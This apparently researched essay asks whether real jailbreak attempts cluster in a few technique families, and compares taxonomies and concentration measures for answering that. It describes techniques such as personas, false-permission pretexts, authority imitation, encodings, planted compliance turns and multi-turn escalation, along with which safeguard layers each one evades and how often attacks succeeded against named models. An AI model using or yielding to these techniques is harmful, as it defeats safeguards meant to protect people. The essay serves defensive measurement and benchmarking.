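# Do real-world jailbreak attempts cluster in a few reusable technique families?

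## What a jailbreak attempt is, and the two possible answers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that gets it to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* uses "safeguards" to mean the technical measures that stop people from getting harmful information or actions out of a model, such as help with nerve agents or ransomware. People try many ways to get past safeguards, but it is less clear whether most attempts reuse a few methods or are spread across a long list of rare ones.

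Published definitions of a jailbreak differ slightly. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) defines it by intent, as a user writing a prompt to get round safety constraints and obtain behaviour the model would otherwise withhold. Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) refers to "techniques that bypass a model's safeguards", which suggests that a technique must succeed to count. Intent is the better test for a study of what people try, because a record of successes alone would mostly show which weaknesses a given model had in a given month, and would miss every technique the model already resists. An attempt is therefore one try at a jailbreak, whether or not it succeeds.

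### What does not count

Someone who simply asks for a bomb recipe has made a harmful request, but not a jailbreak attempt, because they have used no technique to get past a refusal. Maple and colleagues, writing for the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, build their method on this difference. They give a model plain harmful requests, then the same requests rewritten with a known technique, and measure how much worse the model does. MLCommons calls the drop the resilience gap, and reports that none of the 39 models it tested did as well under attack as on the plain requests. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study from the safety research group FAR.AI, ran a similar check on their questions about chemical weapons and explosives. Every model they tested declined almost all of these questions when asked plainly, so the compliance they got later came from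 the techniques they used.

A jailbreak attempt is harder to tell from a plain request when the technique is a lie. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on prompt logs that malicious users of AI coding tools had left behind on computers. The Talos researchers found no sophisticated encoding in the logs. Most of the time the user claimed to have permission, and the model complied. A false claim of permission is a pretext, which is a jailbreak technique even when it takes little effort. But a security tester who owns the server may type the same words, and it is often impossible to tell from the log alone which of the two wrote them. An analyst who classifies these one-line claims as plain requests will get a very different picture of what attackers do than one who counts them as jailbreak attempts.

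Many writers confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C and published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022. It describes applications whose developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content and rely on a boundary between the two that current models do not enforce. The programming site Real Python distinguishes direct injection, in which the user types the rogue instructions, from indirect injection, in which a third party hides them in a web page or document that the model reads. A hidden line that tells an email assistant to forward the user's inbox is an indirect injection. The user is the victim, and forwarding email breaks no safety policy.

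The official categories of jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Maple and colleagues do too, treating it as the kind that targets safety rules, but their classification leaves out indirect prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in text the model reads. That seems right here too, because the question is about what users themselves try, though planted text can contain a jailbreak and a few cases will belong to both categories.

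The last neighbour of the jailbreak attempt is the use of a model whose safeguards have been removed, which takes no clever prompt. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters, run a private copy and change it. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, notes that further training on harmful examples can quickly undo a model's safety training, sometimes with only dozens of examples. Group-IB, a security company, reports prices of $30 to $200 a month for self-hosted models without restrictions. Cisco Talos observed one actor give up on a model with safeguards and move to an uncensored version, which did the job. Counts of jailbreak attempts leave out this kind of use, so they cover only attempts to get past safeguards that are still in place.

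### The layers around a deployed model

A hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, usually has several defences. The innermost is refusal training. Developers show the model examples of good refusals, then use human or AI ratings of its answers to reinforce the behaviour they want. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods change the model's surface behaviour but leave the underlying capability in place. A model that refuses a direct request may still comply when the same request is reworded, broken into steps or set in another context.

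Safety classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. Some developers also screen the model's written reasoning, or run simple detectors on its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, the company notifies the user and passes the request to an older model. Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless as well, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this extra band of blocked requests the safety margin.

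Account monitoring is slower and covers a longer period of behaviour. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and respond to jailbreaks, and some companies have employees review exchanges that an automated system has flagged. The longer period matters because a prompted classifier can miss a harmful task that someone has split into innocent-looking steps or spread over several accounts, as the Frontier Model Forum points out.

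Finally, access controls determine who may use a model, through measures such as identity checks, permission tiers and staged releases. For example, Anthropic also released the model underlying Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5, and at first gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

A technique tends to work against one layer of defence and not another. Disguised text may get past a filter on the prompt but produce an answer that a filter on the output catches. So the mix of techniques in any set of logs partly reflects the defences in place at the time, and two companies with similar users could see different mixes.

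### The main technique families

Timm and colleagues gathered 67 techniques for their tests, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities. Much of that collection, and much of what appears in attackers' logs, falls into a few broad technique families, which are groups of techniques that work in a similar way.

Persona and fiction techniques ask the model to play a character without rules, or wrap the request in a story. A pretext gives a false account of who is asking or why. The common pretexts in the Talos logs were that the user owned the target equipment, or that the work was for a hacking contest or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws. Imitation of authority or policy presents the user's text as if it came from the developer or the system's own rules, both of which models learn to rank above a user's wishes. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can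 bypass AI safeguards* describes research at the Wharton business school which suggests that models may also yield to many of the persuasion tactics that work on people.

Encoding and translation keep the meaning of a request but change its form, by writing it in a cipher, unusual characters or another language, or by sending it as an image of the text. The attacker hopes that safety training included few examples in that form, or that a filter can't read it. Planted examples of compliance are fake earlier turns in the conversation, in which the model appears to have already answered similar requests.

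Gradual escalation starts with a harmless request and moves towards the real one over several turns. It can be very effective. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Cisco's AI threat researchers tested 15 proprietary models from five American companies. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time in a single turn, and between 7.9% and 88.3% over several turns. The models ranked differently in the two settings, so a good single-turn score did not reliably predict how well a model would resist attacks in a longer exchange.

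In automated search, a program generates prompts and keeps revising them. Timm and colleagues call an attack dynamic if it adapts to the target's answers in this way, and static if its text is fixed in advance. They didn't test dynamic attacks because of the expense, but they note that these can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Automated search doesn't quite fit the list because it describes how an attacker found a prompt rather than what the prompt contains.

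The boundaries between these families are hard to draw. Real attacks often combine several of them, and some techniques fit none well. Talos saw people split a risky task across sessions and files, which resembles escalation but doesn't happen within a single conversation. It also saw one group build a platform around neutral verbs so that its requests never sounded malicious.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

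Anthropic's 2026 post sorts jailbreaks into three grades by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers should have blocked, but that falls within the safety margin, or at worst in ambiguous territory, and is unlikely to do harm. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in this grade, including the one that led to the model's temporary suspension. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour that the developer actually wants to prevent, but its narrowness limits what an attacker can do with it. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5, and that making any model fully jailbreak-proof is probably impossible.

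Timm and colleagues wrote 72 harmful requests for each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber) and counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain. In July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations of their techniques, plus 500 that an experienced tester had put together by hand. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the handmade ones were universal. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random combinations and 231 of the handmade ones were. They found none that were universal against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test left out dynamic attacks, which made it fairly easy to pass.

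A universal jailbreak works on many requests, but many people don't necessarily use it. A laboratory may find one and keep it secret, while thousands of people paste in a prompt that no longer works. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks gives separate scores for how many distinct tasks a technique works on and how easily an attacker can get hold of it.

### Head or tail

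Suppose someone collects a large, fair sample of real attempts, sorts them into families and ranks the families by how often they occur. The few most common families are the head, and the many rare ones are the long tail.

The claim that the head dominates means that a short list of technique families, say ten or fewer, covers most attempts, and that a list drawn up from this year's attempts still covers most of next year's. The rival claim is that a large share of attempts falls outside any short list, however carefully chosen. Coverage of 90% on fresh data would refute the rival claim, and coverage of 40% would refute the first. At 65%, either claim could be defended, and the percentage would be more useful than the label. The first claim would also be false if a few families dominated at any given time but kept changing, because last year's list would then be of little use.

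Both claims are about attempts, not how many kinds of attack exist. A catalogue of 100 techniques is no evidence for the tail if people rarely use 90 of them. Counting distinct prompts is even less informative, because Timm and colleagues estimate that their 67 techniques combine into more than 100 million variants.

There are hints in favour of both answers. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Bitsight, a security company, still finds prompts from 2023 in circulation, but expects the next attack to look nothing like DAN, a famous early persona prompt for ChatGPT. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues argue that existing classifications miss the full diversity of attack strategies. Maple and colleagues warn that widely publicised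 styles make up much of the collections researchers test with, and that less visible mechanisms may be underrepresented. If a few techniques dominate such a collection, that could partly reflect how famous they are. None of these observations measures how often people use each technique.

The answer affects where a model's operator should spend money and how many false refusals to accept. If the same few families account for most attempts over time, the operator can collect examples of each, train against them and test every release on them, and the test score will give some indication of how well the model handles real users' attempts. If rare techniques account for most attempts, the same score will overstate how well the model resists them. The operator would then do better to work on defences that don't depend on recognising the technique, such as filters for dangerous content in the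 output or checks on who has access.

Even if a few technique families accounted for most attempts, the rare techniques would not be safe to ignore, since one rare attempt by a capable attacker can matter more than ten thousand clumsy ones. Timm and colleagues also estimate that the cost of breaking a leading model varies more than a hundredfold from one to another, so an attacker blocked by one company may try another company's model.

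## What counts as one technique family

The number of technique families in a set of attacks depends heavily on how finely someone sorts them. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 security papers. Merging duplicates and alternative names left 2,521 distinct attacks, which they sorted into a tree with 507 end categories. They then arranged those categories in a grid of six kinds of technique by four kinds of target. The papers cover more than jailbreaks, and they show which attacks researchers wrote about rather than which ones users tried.

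Some of the variety is only in the names. In GCG, a well-known attack, a program searches for a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for it across 376 papers. Counting each name separately would make this one technique look like a small long tail of different techniques.

### From exact prompt to family

The finest level of grouping is the exact prompt, so two prompts that differ by one space count separately. The next level is the template. Someone who pastes the same persona text in front of a hundred different questions has sent a hundred prompts but used one template. The third level is the technique, here asking the model to answer as a character without rules. Thousands of templates in dozens of languages can use this technique. A family groups the technique with related ones, such as story frames, because they all move the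 request into an imagined setting.

An attack that combines techniques doesn't fit neatly on this ladder, since its techniques can come from several families. Such attacks are too common to ignore. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an analysis of prompt injections in which the median template in a curated collection used three techniques from two classes.

Jailbreak attempts can cluster by technique without clustering by prompt or template. If everyone on a forum writes their own story frame, no prompt or template repeats, but everyone is using the same technique. An operator would find these attempts very hard to stop by blocking known texts, but might find it easy if they could recognise story frames in general.

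### Four schemes and the rules behind them

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, sorted 17 attack methods into six categories. They looked at whether the attacker changes the forbidden question and, if so, how the attacker produces the new version:

- Human-based prompts are ones that people write and share online.
- Obfuscation-based methods disguise or translate the question.
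- Heuristic-based methods take existing jailbreaks and vary them by mutation or random search.
- Feedback-based methods revise a prompt using a score or other signal from the last try.
- Fine-tuning-based methods train a model to write the attacks.
- Parameter-based methods leave the question alone and change the settings that control how the model picks its words.

Most of these categories describe how someone made a prompt, which may not be clear from the finished text. For instance, one of the fine-tuning methods rewrites prompts of the kind that Chu and colleagues call human-based. The scheme works for comparing research methods, but a company often could not apply it to its own logs.

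Giarrusso and colleagues sort jailbreak attempts by what the prompt does to the model. Their seven families are impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, goal conflict, and data poisoning (planting misleading material in the conversation, not in the training data). They treat automated search as a separate dimension. They allow several labels per conversation, so their family counts add up to 2,296 for 1,364 conversations.

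Maple and colleagues also sort by mechanism, but their tree for MLCommons has only four top-level families. Perturbation changes the spelling or phrasing of a request but keeps its meaning. Encoding abuse hides the request in another representation or format. Overt carriers are open attempts in plain language, such as role-play and instructions to override the rules. Composition and ordering covers attacks that depend on how the parts of a prompt fit together. The tree has eight categories and 17 leaves below these families, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps it unchanged.

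The MLCommons scheme assigns each attack to exactly one leaf category, according to its dominant mechanism. Maple and colleagues leave combinations with no dominant technique for a later version, because overlapping labels would make each category's success rate hard to interpret and to compare between releases. That is a good reason for a benchmark, but the same rule can distort a count of real-world attempts, especially if many of them combine techniques.

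The two mechanism-based schemes draw the boundaries between families in different places. Giarrusso and colleagues put misspellings, paraphrases and ciphers in one family, while Maple and colleagues divide them between perturbation and encoding abuse. But Giarrusso and colleagues separate role-play from instructions to ignore the rules, while Maple and colleagues put both in one family. Because neither scheme is a coarser version of the other, converting a published count from one to the other requires going back to the prompts.

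*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, has no fixed list of families. The researchers read about 200 prompts from chat logs and defined 35 techniques by hand. They had GPT-4 look for these and new techniques in nearly 17,000 prompts. GPT-4 returned 105,438 instances, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters by automatically comparing their definitions.

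### How clustering by similarity works

A program can't compare meanings directly, so it first uses an embedding model to turn each piece of text into a long list of numbers, a vector. Texts with related meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which for two vectors a and b is

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The program then merges texts whose similarity is above a threshold that someone has chosen.

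WildTeaming set its threshold for grouping techniques at 0.75. It compared the techniques' definitions rather than their names, because techniques with very different names could have the same definition.

The number of clusters depends on the similarity threshold. An invented example has four definitions: answering as a fictional character, setting the request in a novel, setting it in a film script, and writing it in a cipher. The novel and the film script have a similarity of 0.86, the character and the novel 0.78, the character and the film script 0.71, and the cipher 0.45 with each of the others. A threshold of 0.90 gives four clusters, 0.80 gives three because the novel and the film script merge, and 0.40 gives one.

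At 0.75, the number of clusters also depends on the rule for joining one. If a definition only has to match one member, the character joins because it matches the novel, and there are two clusters. If it has to match every member, the character stays separate because it doesn't match the film script, and there are still three.

The choice of cut-off also affects how many different attacks a method appears to find. WildTeaming also used 0.75 to decide whether two successful attacks on a model were different. Against Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, the first five successful attacks from its own method had an average similarity of 0.72. The average was 0.79 for PAIR, a rival method in which one model keeps rewriting its attacks on another. A typical pair from WildTeaming therefore counted as two attacks and a typical pair from PAIR as one. Both pairs would have counted as two attacks with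 a cut-off of 0.80, and as one with a cut-off of 0.70.

The count of 5,688 clusters is weak evidence for a long tail because it depends on the threshold, the embedding model and how GPT-4 happened to phrase each definition. A person reading the same definitions might merge far more of them. Damianakis and Psounis add that surface edits can inflate diversity measures based on distances between texts, and that the field has no shared standard for deciding whether two techniques differ.

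### Wording, manoeuvre and effect

These schemes mix up different reasons for grouping two attacks. The attacks may use similar words, use the same tactic, or have the same effect inside the model.

Wording is the easiest to measure and is good for finding copies, but it can be a badly misleading guide to technique. A story frame in Italian shares almost no words with one in English. Two copies of a long template can be nearly identical except for one sentence, which sets up a story in one copy and falsely claims permission in the other.

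Grouping attacks by manoeuvre can also give different families from grouping them by their effect on the model. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured two internal signals in small open-weight models, one for recognising that a request is harmful and one for refusing it. It compared a persona prompt, requests reworded by a program, and requests disguised as code. Giarrusso and colleagues put rewording and code disguises in one family, encoding and obfuscation, and personas in another. At first, the persona weakened the refusal signal, rewording weakened the harm signal, and code weakened both. Once the model had started to write its answer, the reworded requests grouped with the persona prompt, and the code requests remained separate.

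So rewording belongs with code if we group attacks by manoeuvre, and with personas if we group them by their effect on the model, at least while it is answering. This compares only three attacks, so I would not redraw any families based on it. But it suggests that looking inside the model won't reveal one correct list of families, since the grouping changed depending on when the measurement was taken.

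Manoeuvre is the most practical basis for counting real attempts. An analyst can see it in a log without access to a proprietary model's internals, and it stays the same when the prompt is translated or reworded.

### One attack under each scheme

An attacker might set a harmful request in a story, claim that someone in authority has approved it, and encode the sensitive part, all in the same attack.

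| Scheme | Label for this attack | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Obfuscation-based, or human-based if the attacker copied it from a public collection | The story and the claimed authority, or all three techniques |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Fiction, encoding and usually a further family for the authority claim | Which technique did most of the work |
| Maple and colleagues | One leaf for the dominant technique, or no place in the scheme if none dominates | At least two of the three techniques |
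| *WILDTEAMING at Scale* | Probably three or more of the 5,688 clusters | How the clusters relate to one another |

The obfuscation label has a precedent. Chu and colleagues tested an attack that combines an encoding with a required opening phrase and a required answer style, and classified it only as obfuscation.

The claimed authority is hard to classify in Giarrusso and colleagues' taxonomy. It is privilege escalation if the user claims that the model is running in administrator mode, and persuasion if the user cites an expert body. If the authority is part of the setting, such as an official training course, it can count as a harmless-looking context, which is in the same family as fiction. The attack then falls into two families instead of three, though the attacker has done much the same thing.

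Allowing only one label can make attempts look more concentrated than they are. If a hundred attempts were all built like this one, a labeller who thinks the encoding is dominant would report 100% encoding, and one who thinks the story is dominant would report 100% fiction. Both reports would show extreme concentration, and each would omit two techniques that every attacker used. A company that saw only the encoding figure might pay for a better decoder and never learn that training its model against story frames was another way to stop the same attempts.

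Giving one attempt several labels creates a different problem. If an attack combines a familiar story frame with a new encoding, an analyst can count it as covered because the story frame is on the list, even though the encoding may be what gets it past the safeguards. It would be better to report both the share of attempts that contain at least one listed technique and the share made up entirely of listed techniques. A large gap would mean that the rare techniques mostly appear alongside common ones.

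### Is the answer built into the categories?

If technique families are defined broadly enough, a few of them will account for most attempts by definition, whatever techniques people use. When each attempt gets one label from a list of k categories, the n most common categories must hold at least n/k of the attempts. In the MLCommons tree, the top three of the four families would hold at least 75% of the attempts that fit the tree. The minimum falls to 37.5% for the top three of its eight categories and about 18% for the top three of its 17 leaves. For the top three of WildTeaming's clusters, it is roughly 0.05% of the instances.

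The objection also applies to the test of whether attempts fit into ten or fewer families. Chu and colleagues have six categories, Giarrusso and colleagues have seven, and the MLCommons tree has four top-level categories. If such a scheme has a place for every attempt, it passes the test whatever the logs contain.

However, a scheme can classify every attack only if its categories are loosely defined. Iyer and colleagues found that 60 of their 507 lowest-level categories were catch-alls, each holding at least ten distinct attacks. The largest, for altered images, held 126. Under strict definitions, some of those attacks would have gone into an "other" category, and its size would have been a useful measure of how many attacks the scheme didn't cover.

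So the claim can be informative if the analyst fixes the definitions before looking at the attempts and allows for attempts that fit none of them. The MLCommons tree dates from February 2026 and the October benchmark didn't revise it, so anyone can test it on attacks that appeared between those dates. Maple and colleagues allow later versions to add leaves but not to reassign old attacks, so any new leaves would be visible as additions. The tree includes prevalence figures, but these describe the sources used to build it and are little evidence of how often users try each technique.

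A classification can gain new entries at its fine levels while its coarse levels stay the same. *SoK* (2026) presents PIAtlas, a classification of prompt injections with six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Its makers add a sub-technique whenever a public source documents one. Damianakis and Psounis's paper, a month later, used a snapshot with 132 sub-techniques and the same six classes and 34 techniques. Someone could cite this as evidence that attackers keep inventing new attacks or that they don't, so a claim about novelty needs to specify which level of the classification it refers to.

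The categories also have to mean the same thing to different people. The standard check is to have two labellers sort the same attacks independently. Raw agreement flatters broad categories, because people will often agree by chance when there are few options or one is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures agreement beyond chance, so two labellers who agree on 85% of prompts but would have agreed on 70% by chance have a κ of only 0.5. Iyer and colleagues had two people label 115 attacks, and report a κ of 0.70 for the 507 leaves and raw agreement of 86.1% for the 24 grid cells. They also had a different model reclassify 200 attacks, and its labels matched the originals 94.5% of the time for the target and 80.5% of the time for the exact cell. Broad families are easier to agree on, partly because there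 are fewer categories to choose from.

The seven families of Giarrusso and colleagues are less well tested. The researchers labelled the conversations by hand and give no figure for agreement between labellers. They also asked GPT-5, OpenAI's model from 2025, to name the techniques in 91 successful attacks. On average, it recovered 22% of the family labels without a list of the families and 26% with one. The low scores may be due to the model or the instructions, and newer models may do better. But a company that had used GPT-5 in this way to label its logs would have got very different family counts from those the researchers would have got by hand.

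Even a stable family whose membership is widely agreed on is of limited use to defenders if they have to stop its members one at a time. A fair test is to build a defence using some members of the family and try it on others that its builders never saw. The defence should also stop a larger share of these unseen members than of unrelated attacks, because a filter on harmful output might block all kinds of attack equally well, and its success would not show where one family ends.

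Chu and colleagues found that even lightweight defences completely stopped their heuristic-based attacks, which start from existing jailbreaks and so produce prompts with similar patterns. That category contains only three methods, though, and they may share wording more than a technique. Encodings would be a harder case, because a filter that decodes text before checking it can handle every encoding it supports but may miss a new one. For that defence, the useful family is "encodings this filter can decode", which is much narrower than "obfuscation".

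## How to measure whether attempts are concentrated

Even after an analyst has settled on a list of families, "most attempts" is ambiguous. It could mean most prompts sent, most people sending them, most distinct texts, most successes or most of the harm done. The answer can differ between these measures, even within one set of logs.

### What to count

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT's models to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations, and collected about a million between April 2023 and May 2024. Many of the jailbreak prompts were exact copies of prompts circulating online. For the seven most prominent, the researchers counted how often each appeared, how many people used it (judging by internet address) and how often it worked. The last column multiplies uses by success rate.

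| Prompt | Uses | Users | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 61.8% | 2,413 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 15.8% | 370 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 68.3% | 1,151 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 65.9% | 582 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 60.8% | 248 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 38.4% | 137 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 71.2% | 195 |

The DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompt ranks first by number of users, second by uses and fourth by successes. Narotica, a persona prompt for sexual fiction, ranks first by uses because its 211 users pasted it about 18 times each, compared with about four times per user for DAN. JailMommy had the highest success rate but the second-fewest successes. A success here means that a toxicity detector flagged the answer, so a calmly worded answer to a dangerous question could count as a failure.

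Counting people can also reveal a large group that barely shows up in a count of attempts. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly in mid-2024. Of these, 114 said they had tried once to get an answer the chatbot had refused to give, and 117 said they had tried several times. If each of the 117 tried twenty times, they would account for more than 95% of the attempts but only about half of the people who tried.

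Counting distinct prompts hides repetition. If all 9,845 uses in the table were exact copies of seven prompts, removing duplicates would leave just those seven, each with the same weight as a prompt that one person tried once. Researchers often remove duplicates before they publish a collection, which is sensible for training a detector but deletes the evidence that a few prompts were used many times.

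Attempts are the right main unit for measuring what people try. The best check is to count how many people use each technique, since a few heavy users can be enough to concentrate attempts in a few techniques. The harm a technique causes matters more for deciding what to defend against, but it is a separate question from how often people use the technique.

### Four measures

If family i accounts for a share pᵢ of the attempts, and family 1 is the most common, the share of the top k families is

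C(k) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

The proportion of attempts that fall into the k most common technique families directly measures whether attempts cluster in a few families. The analyst should choose k before seeing the data, because someone who chooses it afterward can usually find a value that favors their preferred conclusion.

Ordinary cybersecurity already has figures of this kind. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2025) examines attacks by groups that break into a network and stay there for a long time. From 175 reports, the researchers extracted 2,582 instances of techniques listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of intrusion methods. They found 263 different techniques, and the top ten accounted for 22.5% of the instances. If all 263 had been equally common, ten would have accounted for 3.8%. So there is a head, but a list of ten would miss more than three quarters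 of what the intruders did. (The catalogue's categories are narrow, and broader ones would give a higher figure.)

The second measure is the effective number of families:

D = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

If five families are equally common, each has a share of 0.2, the squared shares add up to 0.2, and D, the effective number of families, is 5. If one family has 96% of the attempts and the other four have 1% each, D is about 1.1. Any mix with a D of 5 is as diverse as five equally common families. Competition authorities use the same sum of squares to measure market concentration. On the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, four firms with 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of a market score 2,600 out of 10,000, which corresponds to an effective number of about 3.8.

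Because the shares are squared, small ones have almost no effect on D. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* notes that the number of species in a sample depends heavily on the sample's size, while D depends on it only weakly. D is therefore good for comparing a log of 500 attempts with a log of 50,000, but poor at detecting a long tail of rare techniques.

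Ecologists get round this by reporting several versions together. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes a series of them, the Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare kinds. They range from a plain count of kinds to 1 divided by the largest share, which depends only on the most common kind. D lies between them. All of these treat any two families as completely different, so two kinds of story frame are as far apart as a story frame and a cipher. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends them to account for similarity. That would avoid hard boundaries between families, but the result would depend on how the analyst scored similarity.

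A rank-frequency plot shows the whole distribution. The analyst sorts the families from most to least common and plots the number of attempts in each against its rank, with both axes logarithmic. Under a power law, the family at rank r has a frequency of

f(r) = c × r^(−γ), so log f(r) = log c − γ × log r

which is a straight line with a slope of −γ. If γ is 1, the second family is half as common as the first and the tenth is a tenth as common.

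You can't tell from a straight line alone whether a few kinds of attack account for most attempts, because their share also depends on how many kinds there are. With γ equal to 1, the top ten would account for 56% of attempts if there were 100 kinds, but 30% if there were 10,000.

Other distributions are also easy to mistake for a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warn that the common method of fitting a line to a log-log plot can give badly wrong slopes and doesn't show whether the data follow a power law. They recommend estimating the slope by maximum likelihood, testing whether a power law could plausibly have produced the data, and comparing it with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution. A taxonomy with seven families gives only seven points, far too few for any of these steps.

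The last measure estimates how much the sample has missed. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

chance that the next attempt is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of attempts and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. To see why it works, shuffle the attempts and look at the last one. It is new only if nothing before it was of the same kind, which means that its kind appears once in the whole sample. The chance of this is f₁/n, and the next attempt to arrive is in almost the same position as the last one in the pile.

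Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. After 12 hours of tests on an image-reading program, 447 paths through the code had come up exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. Yet Böhme estimated that the fuzzer had found only 77.6% of the paths it could reach. Similarly, there may be many jailbreak techniques that nobody has recorded, even though an operator may hardly ever encounter one.

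The estimate assumes that the next attempt comes from the same mix as the sample, but attackers learn from earlier attempts. The fuzzer also learned, choosing new inputs based on what earlier ones had found. Ten minutes into one run, a related forecast was that the fuzzer would have covered 71.7% of the program's code five minutes later, but it had covered 83.3% by then. A jailbreak that suddenly spreads across a forum could make a forecast wrong in the same way, so a low chance of something new today is weak evidence about next year.

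### One thousand attempts, counted two ways

An invented sample of 1,000 attempts contains three templates, used 200, 150 and 100 times, and 550 other prompts that appear once each. The analyst first counts by exact prompt, ignoring the request inserted into each template. The squared shares are 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.01 for the templates, and 550 × 0.001² = 0.00055 for the other prompts combined. They add up to 0.07305, so the effective number of prompts is 1/0.07305, or about 13.7. Since 550 of the 1,000 attempts use prompts that appear only once, the estimated chance that the next prompt is new is 55%.

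The analyst then reads the prompts and sorts them into five families of 500, 200, 120, 100 and 80 attempts. The squared shares add up to 0.3208, so the effective number of families is about 3.1. No family appears exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new family is zero.

| Measure | By exact prompt | By family |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen | 553 | 5 |
| Share of the top three | 45% | 82% |
| Effective number | 13.7 | 3.1 |
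| Chance that the next attempt is of a new kind | 55% | 0% |

Both descriptions are correct. The first column matters to a company that blocks known texts, and the second matters to a company that can train its model to recognise the five manoeuvres.

The 14 most common prompts cover only 46% of the attempts, so an effective number of 13.7 doesn't mean that about 14 prompts cover most of them. The figure is low because it is based on squared shares, and the 550 one-off prompts make up more than half of the attempts but less than 1% of the sum of squares. The Hill number that weights each prompt in proportion to its share, without squaring, is about 103. Anyone who reports an effective number for jailbreaks should also give the top-k share.

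Finding no attempts outside the five families does not show that none exist. If other families made up 0.3% of all attempts, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that the Good-Turing estimate works well when there is a heavy tail of rare kinds but can fail when frequencies fall quickly, and that no other method is proportionally accurate for every distribution. A zero could therefore mean that other families were too rare to measure in this sample, or that the analyst made every prompt fit one of the five.

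Attacks that combine techniques complicate all these formulas, because each attempt belongs to several kinds. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, GPT-4 found an average of 6.26 techniques per prompt. If an analyst divides by the total number of technique mentions, a technique that appeared once in every prompt would have a share of only about 16% and would look like a minor part of a long tail. Dividing by the number of attempts instead fixes this. The shares then add up to more than 100%, so the effective number loses its usual meaning, but the analyst can still calculate the proportion of attempts that contain at least one of the top k techniques.

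### How each source distorts the mix

No public source is a random sample of jailbreak attempts. Public chat logs are skewed by who takes part. Zhao and colleagues ran their chatbot on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so they expect that many of its users worked in computing. People had also posted the link in several Reddit communities, and because the chatbot didn't require an account, it may have attracted users who wanted to say things they wouldn't say under their own names. Of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual. The service also asked users twice for permission to publish their conversations, which gave anyone planning a serious crime good reason to avoid it.

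Private use seems different. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, people who said they had tried to get round a refusal gave three motives about equally often: entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and getting specific information. The survey covers people whose chats never appear in a public log, but Grosse and Ebert asked them why they did it, not which techniques they used.

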